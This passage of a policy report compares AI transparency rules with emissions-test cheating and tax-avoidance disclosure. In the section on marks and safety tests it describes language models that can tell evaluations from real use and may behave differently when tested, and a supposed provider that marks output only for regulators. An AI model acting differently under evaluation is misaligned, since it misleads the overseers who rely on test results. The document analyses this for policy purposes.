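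In December the lab also listed 46 models that it thought lacked a required summary, up from 20 in August. The count is preliminary, and the rise does not necessarily mean companies are complying less. Developers have released more models since August, and the lab had planned to start counting some closely related models separately. Models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

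### Whether disclosure changes anything

A disclosure changes behaviour only if somebody understands it, has an alternative and puts enough pressure on the company. Shen and colleagues doubt that AI disclosures meet these conditions. Few customers read documents about training data, and if every capable model trained on the open web, customers who object have no alternative.

Companies can also comply with food labelling rules in ways that help nobody. After the US made sesame a labelled allergen, some food makers added sesame to their products and listed it, because this was easier than guaranteeing its absence. The word "may" in the Californian documents has a similar effect, because a developer that says its data may include copyrighted or personal information is covered whether or not it does, and has no reason to remove any.

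The first disclosures can also become a model for the rest, and Goodwin expected other developers to base theirs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This resembles Kane's point that a workaround becomes harder to close as more firms rely on it.

### Trade secrets, security and the xAI lawsuit

A company can have a good reason to give a short answer. How it selects, mixes and cleans its data affects the quality of its model, and competitors would like to know. The Commission accepted this when it wrote the form. The form requires little information about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the deal, and it does not require the exact mix of sources.

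Security is another reason to limit detail. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that some well-known image datasets, published as lists of web addresses, included addresses on expired domains. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images. A detailed list of the sites that a developer regularly crawls could help someone plant harmful material in the same way.

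xAI took the trade-secret argument to court on 29 December 2025, three days before California's law came into force. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed that the law unconstitutionally takes its property and forces it to speak. As Goodwin (2026) reports, xAI argued that naming any source "beyond the Internet writ large" would give away its secrets.

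The Institute for Law & AI doubts that a high-level summary would reveal so much. For example, a company with a clever new way to filter data could disclose that it filters data but not explain how.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI data disclosure law while xAI's challenge continues, finding that the company had not yet shown it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI appealed and that a federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

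The lawsuit could weaken the law even if xAI loses. California's lawyers have defended the law by stressing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. If the state later sues a developer over a vague summary, the developer can cite that argument in its defense.

### Liability for what a company has already said

A company that meets a disclosure rule can still be sued. Coca-Cola sold a drink that was more than 99% apple and grape juice under a label that featured pomegranate and blueberry. The juice company POM Wonderful sued, and Coca-Cola replied that its label followed the federal rules. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that a competitor could still sue over a misleading label. Shen and colleagues describe the suit as successful, but the ruling only allowed it to proceed, and a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

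An AI developer faces a similar risk when its disclosure conflicts with its conduct or its other statements. xAI states in its EU summary that it "respects opt-out signals". A website owner whose server logs showed xAI's crawler ignoring such a signal could quote that sentence in court. Reddit relied on this kind of conflict when it sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

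California's frontier-developer law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the safety framework they must publish. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. It also sets out how Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Unlike the training-data summaries, such a framework contains commitments that outsiders can compare with what the company does.

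In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute could lead companies to write their frameworks more carefully, or to promise less in them.

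The frontier law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which they cannot tell from a vague training-data summary.

### Why some disclosure systems improve and others decay

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. In the policies that worked, people used the information to make choices, and companies noticed and changed what they did in the way the policy intended. Fung, Graham and Weil thought that disclosure systems naturally tend to decay, because the costs fall on a few companies, which have good reason to look for loopholes and lobby for weaker rules, while the benefits are spread thinly over many people. Systems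 tend to improve when organised users, or groups acting for them, keep pressing for better information and some of the disclosing companies also gain from it. Company accounts are the usual example, since investors and analysts depend on them and sound companies want to show that they are sound.

AI disclosure has some of these advantages. Copyright holders are organised, and Maynard notes that 38 of their organisations have complained that the EU's rules give them too little information. Researchers now grade the summaries, and the Commission can revise its form. Some developers also gain from openness. Bria volunteered that it had trained on up to 479 million images when it could have ticked a box. But Bria has little to lose from disclosure because its data is licensed, whereas a developer that trained on most of the web has more to lose.

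Transparency rules are weakest where they rely on users to respond to disclosures. Customers seldom seem to choose a model for its training data, and the size bands would not help them if they did. A rights holder might act on a named dataset, but large developers rarely name one.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a broader yearly scorecard led by Stanford researchers, awards developers up to 100 points for disclosing how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. One criterion, shown in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, is whether the company discloses how it acquired its data, for example by crawling the web, licensing it or paying people to create it.

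According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The drop exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and engaged with the researchers did considerably better.

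Companies' scores differed widely. IBM scored 95, AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index's researchers interpret this as a sign that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to aim for a top one.

The index appeared before California's training-data law took effect and before the EU could fine anyone, so it mainly reflects what companies chose to publish. The mandates have since produced many more documents, and the EU count rose from 4 labelled summaries in January 2026 to 80 in December, but quality has changed less. Microsoft improved from a D and an F for Phi-4 to a C+ and a C for its newest graded models. Every OpenAI summary that the lab has graded, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

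## Passing the test without meeting the aim: vehicle emissions

A misleading test result is harder to spot than a vague training-data summary, because a product can do well in a test and badly outside it. Vehicle emissions are the best-documented case. American and European authorities have tested the exhaust of new cars for more than fifty years, and manufacturers have found both lawful and unlawful ways to pass.

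### Tuning to the test, and defeat devices

A regulator cannot follow every car, so it tests a few examples of each model in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Everyone uses the same published schedule so that the results are comparable. But engineers can also learn from the schedule which speeds, loads and temperatures count. Cutting pollution usually uses more fuel, reduces power or costs money, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to do it only under those conditions.

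Much of this tuning is legal, so it counts as avoidance. The rules of Europe's old laboratory test let manufacturers tape over gaps in the bodywork, pump the tyres up hard or test in a warm room, all of which lower fuel consumption.

Using a defeat device is evasion. The American definition, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), covers any device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Software counts as a device if it senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the controls in response. The exceptions are for protecting the vehicle from damage or accident, for starting the engine, and for conditions the official test largely covers. The definition does not require an intention to cheat. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspects a defeat device, it may test the vehicle in ordinary driving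 conditions, and the eCFR then requires the manufacturer to show that there isn't one. The OCC wanted to put a similar burden of proof on stablecoin issuers.

### Truck engines in 1998

The emissions test for American truck engines simulated stop-and-go city driving, as the trade publication Truckinginfo explained, but long-distance trucks mostly run at steady highway speeds. Injecting fuel slightly earlier in an engine's cycle saves fuel but makes combustion hotter, which produces more nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. In the 1990s, makers of heavy diesel engines programmed them to use this earlier timing at highway speeds. According to the EPA, seven companies sold 1.3 million such engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

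Because the engines passed the official test, that test alone could not have revealed the problem. The EPA discovered it in 1997 when it tested one company's engine, according to an account on the website Dieselduck. In October 1998 the companies agreed to pay a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then the largest in American environmental law. The EPA expected the whole settlement to cost the companies more than $1 billion and to prevent 75 million tons of nitrogen oxide emissions by 2025.

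The settlement did not decide whether the companies had broken the law. The government alleged in a Federal Register (1998) notice that they had not adequately disclosed the software and that it was a defeat device. Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers* reported that the companies denied breaking any law, and in Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* they said the agency had known about the problem with the test. If the EPA knew and did not object, the companies were avoiding a badly designed test, but if they hid the software, they were evading a ban.

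Regulators responded by testing more kinds of driving. The companies had to pass extra tests designed to catch new defeat devices. These included a "not-to-exceed" limit, under which emissions averaged over as little as thirty seconds had to stay below 1.25 times the standard across a wide range of speeds and loads. The companies also had to meet the 2004 emission limits by October 2002, fifteen months early. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the court to postpone that deadline, and Judge Kennedy refused.

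This limit also had gaps. It did not apply at low speeds, at light loads or in some weather, and a stretch of driving counted only if the engine stayed within the covered range for at least thirty consecutive seconds. In 2020 the EPA reported that less than a tenth of the data from a typical road test qualified. It adopted a replacement in 2022, more than twenty years after the settlement.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

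In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, set out to show that diesel cars could be clean. American limits on nitrogen oxides were stricter than European ones, so the group expected diesels sold in the United States to do well on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable analysers in three cars and drove the cars in ordinary traffic, mostly in California. The university had developed such equipment for the truck-engine makers after the 1998 settlements required them to measure emissions on the road.

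A BMW stayed within the limit in most driving. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its models for the following year, the company admitted that its software detected tests from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and fully ran the emission controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

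The researchers were not looking for fraud. They needed only a car, an analyser and a road, not Volkswagen's permission or source code. News reports such as e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* still describe the ICCT as the group that helped uncover the scandal.

Outright cheating was the smaller part of the problem. In 2016 the British government tested 37 popular diesel models and found no device like Volkswagen's in any other maker's cars. Yet the newest models emitted about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, more than six times the laboratory limit of 80. Many manufacturers had programmed their cars to clean the exhaust less in cool weather, and said that this protected the engine. In 2020 the EU's top court ruled that manufacturers could not rely on the legal exception for engine protection merely to prevent clogging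 and ageing.

### Europe's new tests

From September 2017, Europe required new models to pass a test for nitrogen oxides and particles on public roads, with an analyser attached to the car. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, so a diesel could emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre. From 2020 the allowance for new models fell to about 1.5 times the limit. Researchers who later measured passing traffic with roadside sensors found that diesels approved under the tougher rules emitted far less than earlier ones.

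For carbon dioxide and fuel consumption, Europe only replaced the laboratory test. The new test is longer and faster and takes account of optional equipment. The table shows how the gap, the percentage by which a car's emissions on the road exceed its official figure, has changed over time. Most of the figures come from Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, a report for the ICCT. The 2024 figure comes from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, published by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

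| Cars first registered in | Official test | Source of road figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' reports | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' reports | About 37% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' reports | About 8% |
| 2021 | New | Fuel meters in cars | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Fuel meters in cars | 19% |
| 2021, plug-in hybrids | New | Fuel meters in cars | 265% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids | New | Fuel meters in cars | 401% |
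| 2024, plug-in hybrids | New | Fuel meters in cars | About 500% |

Under the old test, the gap between official and on-road emissions grew by about two percentage points a year for fifteen years as manufacturers learned the test, which is what Kane would have expected. The new test then cut the gap sharply, but mostly by correcting the official figure. For a car that emits 137 grams per kilometre on the road, the official figure would have been 100 under the old test, with a gap of 37%, and is about 127 under the new one, with a gap of 8%. Buyers get better information, but the car still emits the same amount on the road.

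The jump between 2018 and 2021 is partly an effect of the data. Drivers who log their fuel on the German website Spritmonitor mostly own their cars, and the gap for 2021 to 2023 was 11% to 12% in the site's data, compared with 18% to 19% in the meters' data. The estimates also depend on the method. An earlier study by ICCT (2024) used the same website and estimated the 2022 gap at 14.1%, while an early official sample of 617,000 cars with meters gave 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to InsideEVs. But the gap has started to grow again in both the website's and the meters' data.

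Manufacturers also had a reason to inflate their emissions on the new test, because their targets for 2025 and 2030 were percentage cuts from a starting point measured with it. A higher starting point would make those targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that some manufacturers were testing cars with the automatic engine stop switched off, or with a run-down battery, which raised the measured emissions. The EU based the starting point on measured values instead of the higher ones that manufacturers declared, a rare example of officials closing a gap before firms had profited from it.

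According to the European Environment Agency, all new cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters since 2021. The meters have produced good evidence but have not narrowed the gap between official and on-road emissions, because manufacturers' targets still depend only on the official figures. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while on-road emissions fell by 15%. Among cars with an exhaust, they estimate that official emissions fell by 16% and on-road emissions by 1%. On-road testing worked for nitrogen oxides because cars that failed could not be sold, whereas a bad fuel meter reading has no such consequence.

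### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has both a battery that its owner can charge and a petrol or diesel engine. Its official figure depends on the "utility factor", the share of driving that the rules assume is electric. T&E (2025) notes that this share rests on fixed assumptions about how often people charge. In simplified form, if the car emits E grams per kilometre with an empty battery and nothing on electricity, and the utility factor is U, then

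official emissions = (1 − U) × E

A car with E = 160 and a utility factor of 85% has an official figure of 24 grams. If its owner drives 25% of the distance on electricity, it emits 120 grams, five times the official figure, although the car works exactly as the manufacturer described. Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute, found an average share of about 25% for roughly a million cars.

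Plug-in hybrids often run their engines even when the battery is charged, which raises their emissions. T&E found that those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the test. From the 2023 cars to the 2024 cars, the official figure fell by 15% while the road figure rose by 5%. Plug-in hybrids now emit only 14% less on the road than ordinary combustion cars.

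The formula produced this gap from the start, without any cheating, and manufacturers had good reason to sell the cars it favoured. The EU decided to correct the utility factor in two steps. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, judged that the first step, in 2025, was still too optimistic and that the second would be about right. In *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), a March letter to the Commission's president, the car industry asked the Commission not to go ahead with the second step.

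The Commission said in June that it would go ahead on 29 November 2026. The day before, it proposed to wait until 1 January 2030 for cars that can drive at least 80 kilometres on electricity, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). It argued that the delay would give manufacturers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids. Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* reports that it also argued the delay would keep the calculations consistent. It promises regular updates from 2030, based on real driving. Member states or the European Parliament can still object. As with the OCC's rule on stablecoin rewards, officials identified the gap and wrote a correction, then backed down under industry pressure.

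### Monitoring in the car itself

Euro 7, the newest set of EU vehicle standards, began to apply to new car and van models on the same day, 29 November 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reports that it extends to brakes and tyres. It also requires on-board monitoring, sensors and software that track a car's exhaust emissions during driving. GSFleet, a fleet-management company, says the driver gets a warning if wear or a fault pushes emissions over the limit. IGARR's *Updates to the type-approval of OBFCM devices and OBM system* (2025) describes draft rules that also cover "inducement", ways of pressing a driver who ignores the warning to get the car repaired.

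Cars approved under Euro 7 must also send their fuel-meter readings wirelessly to the manufacturer, which passes them on to the authorities. Until now most readings have come from garage visits, and the 2023 data covered only 13% of that year's new combustion cars. Purely electric cars do not need energy meters until 2030, according to EUR-Lex.

On-board monitoring observes the car all the time, so detecting an official test is much less useful. But a dishonest manufacturer could instead tamper with the monitor, which it also builds. According to EU Monitor, the regulation therefore provides for authorities to check the monitors and for security measures against tampering. Only new models have the system so far, and it is too early to say whether it reduces emissions. In December 2025 the Commission already proposed to simplify vehicle testing and amend Euro 7. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers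 back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) reports that parliamentary committees backed a package in November that includes later pollution limits for trucks. The full Parliament is due to vote in December.

### Who gains from gaming

Reynaert and Sallee (2021) argue in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* that car buyers usually gain when manufacturers game the tests behind official figures. Gaming a test is cheaper than improving an engine, and competition leads manufacturers to pass some of the saving on to buyers as lower prices. A false figure can lead someone to choose the wrong car, but a buyer who would have chosen the same model anyway loses nothing by being misled. In simulations based on the European car market, the gain from lower prices was much larger than the harm from bad choices over a wide range of assumptions.

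The harm falls on everyone else, because the carbon dioxide that the standard was meant to prevent still enters the air. Governments that tax cars by their official emissions also lose revenue. Buyers who knew this would still have little reason to complain. In a summary of the working paper, Reynaert and Sallee say that a policy such as an emission standard roughly triples what a firm gains from gaming when its competitors are honest. A strict standard that nobody checks on the road therefore puts honest firms under more pressure than a lax one.

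Weak marking of AI output divides gains and losses in a similar way. A provider that marks badly saves some money, and customers who want to pass off AI output as their own work prefer an unmarked product. The people who might be deceived are third parties who may never have heard of the provider, so customer complaints are unlikely to expose weak marks.

### The same gap in AI marks and safety tests

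Testing an AI mark on a fresh file straight from the generator is like testing a car in a laboratory, because in ordinary use people compress, crop, screenshot and repost files. Suppose a provider's detector finds the mark in 98 of 100 fresh images but in only 60 of them after typical sharing on social media. The provider can truthfully report 98%. The Commission interprets "robust" to include ordinary handling, so the EU's rule covers these changes in principle. But if providers choose which changes to test, they can choose those that their marks survive. If the authorities publish a fixed list instead, engineers can tune the mark to the list, as they once tuned cars to the old driving schedule.

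An AI provider could also copy Volkswagen by marking output reliably only for accounts that seem to belong to regulators or researchers. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

Plug-in hybrids are the closest comparison to the EU's marking duty. Regulators calculate the cars' official emissions on the assumption that owners will plug them in, and the marking duty relies on people using a detector when they doubt a picture. Both the car and the mark can work as designed while hardly anyone plugs in or checks. The EU eventually measured how often people charge their cars, but no comparable figure exists for how often people check pictures.

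Safety tests raise a different version of the problem, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. The results in the reports that California's frontier law requires come from such tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts from both evaluations and real use. Shown one of each, the best model could have picked out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This ability makes a good test result weaker evidence about ordinary use, though it does not prove that a model behaves better in tests.

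A model can learn during training to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, without an engineer programming it to do so. A developer could then unknowingly publish accurate test results that give a false picture of the product. California's ban on materially false statements would probably not apply.

A developer can also submit a specially prepared model for testing, much as carmakers prepared cars for the old test. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to a public chatbot ranking that was tuned for conversation and differed from the version it released. The ranking was voluntary, but the same substitution could make a mandatory report misleading.

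### Where the comparison breaks down

A carmaker is responsible for its engine wherever the car goes, but an AI provider does not control the platforms that delete its metadata. A mark that fails in use may therefore be weak evidence of whether the provider acted honestly. Fining the provider for every lost mark would be like fining a carmaker when garages remove its exhaust filters.

Outsiders also find it harder to test watermarks than vehicle emissions. West Virginia University's engineers could measure Volkswagen's exhaust with their own instruments, but testing for a watermark usually requires the provider's detector or secret key. A provider that restricts access to its detector, as Anthropic does for text, controls both the system being tested and the tool for testing it. Random audits of marks in ordinary use would require rules that give auditors access to the detectors.

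Emission limits and labelling rules differ most in what can be measured. The aim of an emission limit is cleaner air, and grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre are close enough to that aim that two laboratories can agree whether a car meets it. Labels are supposed to keep people from being deceived, and deception has no comparable unit. An auditor can count how many images carry a label, how many viewers notice it, or how many correctly say that AI made the image, but a company could do well on one count and badly on another.

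A good score could even hide a new harm. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. The same could happen with the two pictures of the terrace in Porto. If the hotel labels its picture and the former guest posts an identical one without a label, the hotel has complied fully, but the guest's picture may look more genuine than if nobody used labels.

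## Making avoidance itself reportable: tax

Volkswagen's software escaped notice for years, until a research group happened to test the cars on ordinary roads. Since 2004 British law has tried to prevent such delays in discovering tax avoidance by requiring people who design and sell certain avoidance schemes to report each new one to the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), even if it is legal. HMRC defines avoidance as "using the tax law to get a tax advantage that Parliament never intended", which is close to Kane's meaning.

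### How the British regime works

Suppose a firm of advisers designs a partnership that makes a large loss on paper, which investors can set against their salaries to reduce their income tax. The firm, known as the scheme's promoter, first checks the scheme against the hallmarks, a legal list of features that suggest avoidance. They include a fee that depends on the tax saved, a wish to keep the scheme secret from HMRC or competitors, and a standard product sold to many customers. The scheme must be reported if it has at least one hallmark and saving tax is a main benefit.

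The firm then explains to HMRC how the scheme works. HMRC issues a reference number, the firm passes it to its clients, and each client writes it on their tax return. Since 2011 firms have also had to give HMRC a list of their clients. HMRC can accept that the scheme works, challenge it in court or advise ministers to change the law.

*Tax avoidance* (2012), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, shows how quickly the government can respond to a disclosure. On 5 March 2012 a promoter disclosed a scheme that used a property business to create artificial losses for wealthy people. Ministers announced a change in the law on 13 March, and Parliament later backdated the change to that day. The auditors chose this case as an example of prompt action, so eight days is close to the best the system could do. Before 2004 HMRC mostly learned of schemes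 from tax returns, which arrived months after the end of the tax year.

Promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes in the first eight years, peaking at 607 in 2005–06. Over the same period HMRC initiated 93 changes to tax law to reduce avoidance, though it might have initiated some of them without the disclosures. HMRC estimated in 2009 that the regime brought in between £225 million and £650 million a year.

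Promoters responded to the new laws as Kane would have expected. HMRC had counted 82 variants of the partnership scheme by 2012. After Parliament legislated against these schemes in March 2007, promoters developed others that used tax relief on interest payments, which put a further £1.1 billion of tax at risk. HMRC began to recommend broader, principles-based laws to cover a family of similar schemes.

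Early warning also did little to speed up cases against people who had already used a scheme. A promoter disclosed one scheme involving employee trusts in July 2007, HMRC opened enquiries in September 2008, and in 2012 it still didn't expect a tribunal hearing until the following year. Users could keep the disputed money in the meantime. HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies in August 2012.

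### Promoters who do not report

The duty worked best on firms that had a reputation to protect. Tax practitioners told the auditors that the large accountancy firms had become less active in selling schemes, and that small specialist firms now sold most of them. A promoter who wanted to avoid reporting could get a lawyer's opinion that the scheme had no hallmark. Even if the opinion was wrong, it normally gave the promoter a "reasonable excuse", which protected them from a penalty. Between September 2007 and late 2012 HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to report and imposed only 11 penalties, of £5,000 each. Parliament had raised the maximum penalty to £1 million, but HMRC had not yet used the new maximum.

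Disclosures have since fallen sharply. The minister Mel Stride told Parliament in April 2019 that promoters had disclosed just over 60 schemes since 2014, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance* (2019). That is about a dozen a year, compared with 131 in 2011–12. Promoters may be selling fewer schemes or reporting fewer of those they sell.

Avoidance seems to have fallen, and some of what remained seems not to have been fully disclosed. In 2010–11 HMRC put the income tax, national insurance and capital gains tax lost to avoidance at £2.1 billion. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* estimates that schemes sold mainly to individuals cost about £0.5 billion in the same three taxes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest a fall of roughly three quarters, while disclosures fell by about nine tenths. HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised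 Remuneration schemes* says that many promoters and users of schemes that pay people through loans and trusts did not make full disclosures.

A 2021 law lets HMRC issue a reference number for any scheme that it reasonably suspects a promoter should have reported. By September 2022, HMRC had done so for 19 schemes, according to Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21*. HMRC therefore depends less on promoters' cooperation, but it still has to find the scheme first.

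### The general anti-abuse rule

Disclosure alerts officials to a scheme but does not stop it from working. In 2013 Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule, which lets HMRC cancel the tax saving from an abusive scheme even if the scheme fits the words of the law. The rule gives the government a limited version of the power that parents have over Kane's comic-reading child.

The rule is deliberately narrow. Graham Aaronson, the lawyer who led the review behind it, advised against a broad version and recommended one aimed only at abusive arrangements. HMRC must show that nobody could reasonably regard using the scheme as a reasonable course of action, and it must consult an independent panel before applying the rule. This test protects ordinary tax planning, but it also protects many schemes that Parliament would dislike. Under a 60% penalty added in 2016, users of an abusive scheme can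 lose more than the tax they hoped to save.

### American rules and the problem of procedure

In the US, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can name a "listed transaction" that it regards as tax avoidance. Taxpayers must then report any transaction that is the same or "substantially similar", so a small change to a scheme doesn't remove the duty. For years the IRS added to the list by publishing a notice. This was quick, but it skipped the usual steps of publishing a draft rule, inviting comments and considering them.

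Mann Construction, a Michigan building firm, paid for life insurance for its two owners through an employee trust from 2013 to 2017. The IRS decided that this matched a transaction it had listed as reportable in a 2007 notice, and fined the company $10,000 and the owners $8,642 and $7,794 for not reporting it. In March 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for the firm, in an opinion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sixth Circuit Holds IRS Didn’t Comply With APA in Issuing Notice* (2022). The court held that the IRS should have invited comments before issuing the notice, because the notice created a new legal duty and Congress had not clearly exempted the IRS from this requirement. According to Mondaq's *Obtaining Refunds of Section 6707A and Section 6707 Penalties*, the ruling cast doubt on 36 notices of listed transactions and six notices of other reportable transactions.

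The Supreme Court had already made such challenges easier in 2021, when it allowed a lawsuit against the reporting rules before the IRS had enforced them. In November 2022, the US Tax Court struck down another notice, on tax deductions for land conservation. The IRS proposed a replacement regulation a month later but did not finish it until October 2024. An agency therefore needs clear legal authority to update its list of workarounds quickly, or avoiders can challenge the list on procedural grounds.

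### Bank information and the money that moved

Governments have also had to deal with avoidance of a transparency rule. French banks report their customers' investment income to the French tax authority, but for decades Swiss banks did not. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened sanctions against any tax haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third were with other havens, probably signed just to reach 12. Under the treaties, a government could ask only about a particular taxpayer whom it already had reason to suspect.

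*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) describes a wealth manager for one of the richest people in France. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, he was secretly recorded suggesting that his client move $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

To find out how common such moves were, Johannesen and Zucman used confidential data on deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. For pairs of countries, such as France and Switzerland, they compared the change in deposits after a treaty with the change in pairs that had no treaty. They estimated that a treaty changed the logarithm of deposits by −0.1156, a reduction of about 11%. They assumed that tax evaders owned half the money, in which case the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

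Most of that money did not return to its owners' home countries. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that had one. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Deposits between banks, which are unrelated to personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties, so a general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the shift.

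Moving the money was displacement. It broke no treaty, although the account holders were already evading tax by hiding their income. The requirement for 12 treaties also gave havens a reason to do no more than the minimum. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

### The Common Reporting Standard

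In 2014 governments agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Banks in participating countries identify their foreign customers and report their balances and investment income every year. Tax authorities then exchange this information automatically, whether or not they suspect anyone. By 2022 the standard covered 118 tax administrations and about €12.6 trillion of offshore wealth.

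Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimated that deposits in havens fell by 11.5%. They also found that cross-border deposits in the United States, which did not join the standard, rose by about $55 billion. This was more than the $45 billion that left the havens, so some of the increase must have come from elsewhere.

But deposits are an incomplete measure of success, because an owner can leave money abroad and start declaring it. In *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, Parrinello (2026) concludes from the standard's first decade that offshore wealth has not shrunk but governments can see more of it. Researchers using Danish tax data estimated that the standard closed about 70% of the gap in tax on offshore wealth. The treaties seem to have achieved much less. Parrinello warns, however, that tax authorities in other countries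 may receive worse data or lack the capacity to use it.

The standard also has gaps. According to Parrinello, the wealth that banks in havens report is about 40% below independent estimates. Some owners bought property, which the standard does not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate. Others hold their wealth through companies. A company that mainly holds investments must reveal its owners, but a company with a real business need not. The customer declares which kind it is, and the bank has little reason to dispute this.

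Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank show that it did not have to report 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries. Smaller firms, such as trust companies and investment funds, had to report it instead, and customers controlled some of these firms. The standard had turned third-party reporting into something close to self-reporting by taxpayers, similar to AI developers summarizing their own training data.

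Crypto-assets were another gap. The OECD has written a separate framework under which exchanges and wallet providers report their users' identities and transactions, and 76 countries had committed to it by January 2026. The first exchanges of data are due in 2027 or 2028, depending on the country, more than a decade after the original standard.

### Reporting schemes that defeat reporting

In 2017 the G7 finance ministers asked the OECD to consider rules against arrangements designed to get around the standard. The OECD's *Model Mandatory Disclosure Rules for CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures* (2018) requires suppliers of such arrangements to report them. An arrangement is reportable if one can reasonably conclude that it is designed to circumvent the standard, is marketed as doing so or has that effect. The rules also list known methods, such as using a product that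 resembles a bank account but does not legally count as one. Arrangements that merely happen to go unreported under the standard are exempt if this does not undermine the standard's purpose.

Under the OECD's *Mandatory Disclosure Rules for Addressing CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures* (2023), promoters, who design or market an arrangement, must report it within 30 days of making it available. Lawyers, accountants and others who help must report if they know, or should know, what the arrangement does. A bank that only processes routine payments usually does not have to report. If a lawyer's duty of secrecy prevents a report, or every adviser is outside the country, the client must report instead, so that people cannot escape the rule through their choice of adviser.

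The OECD argues that such rules can work even if people who hide money also try to hide the scheme, because these schemes usually depend on regulated firms that are likely to comply. It also cites research suggesting that many rich people prefer complex structures that satisfy the formal rules to not declaring their income. The duty to report is therefore more useful against avoidance than against outright evasion.

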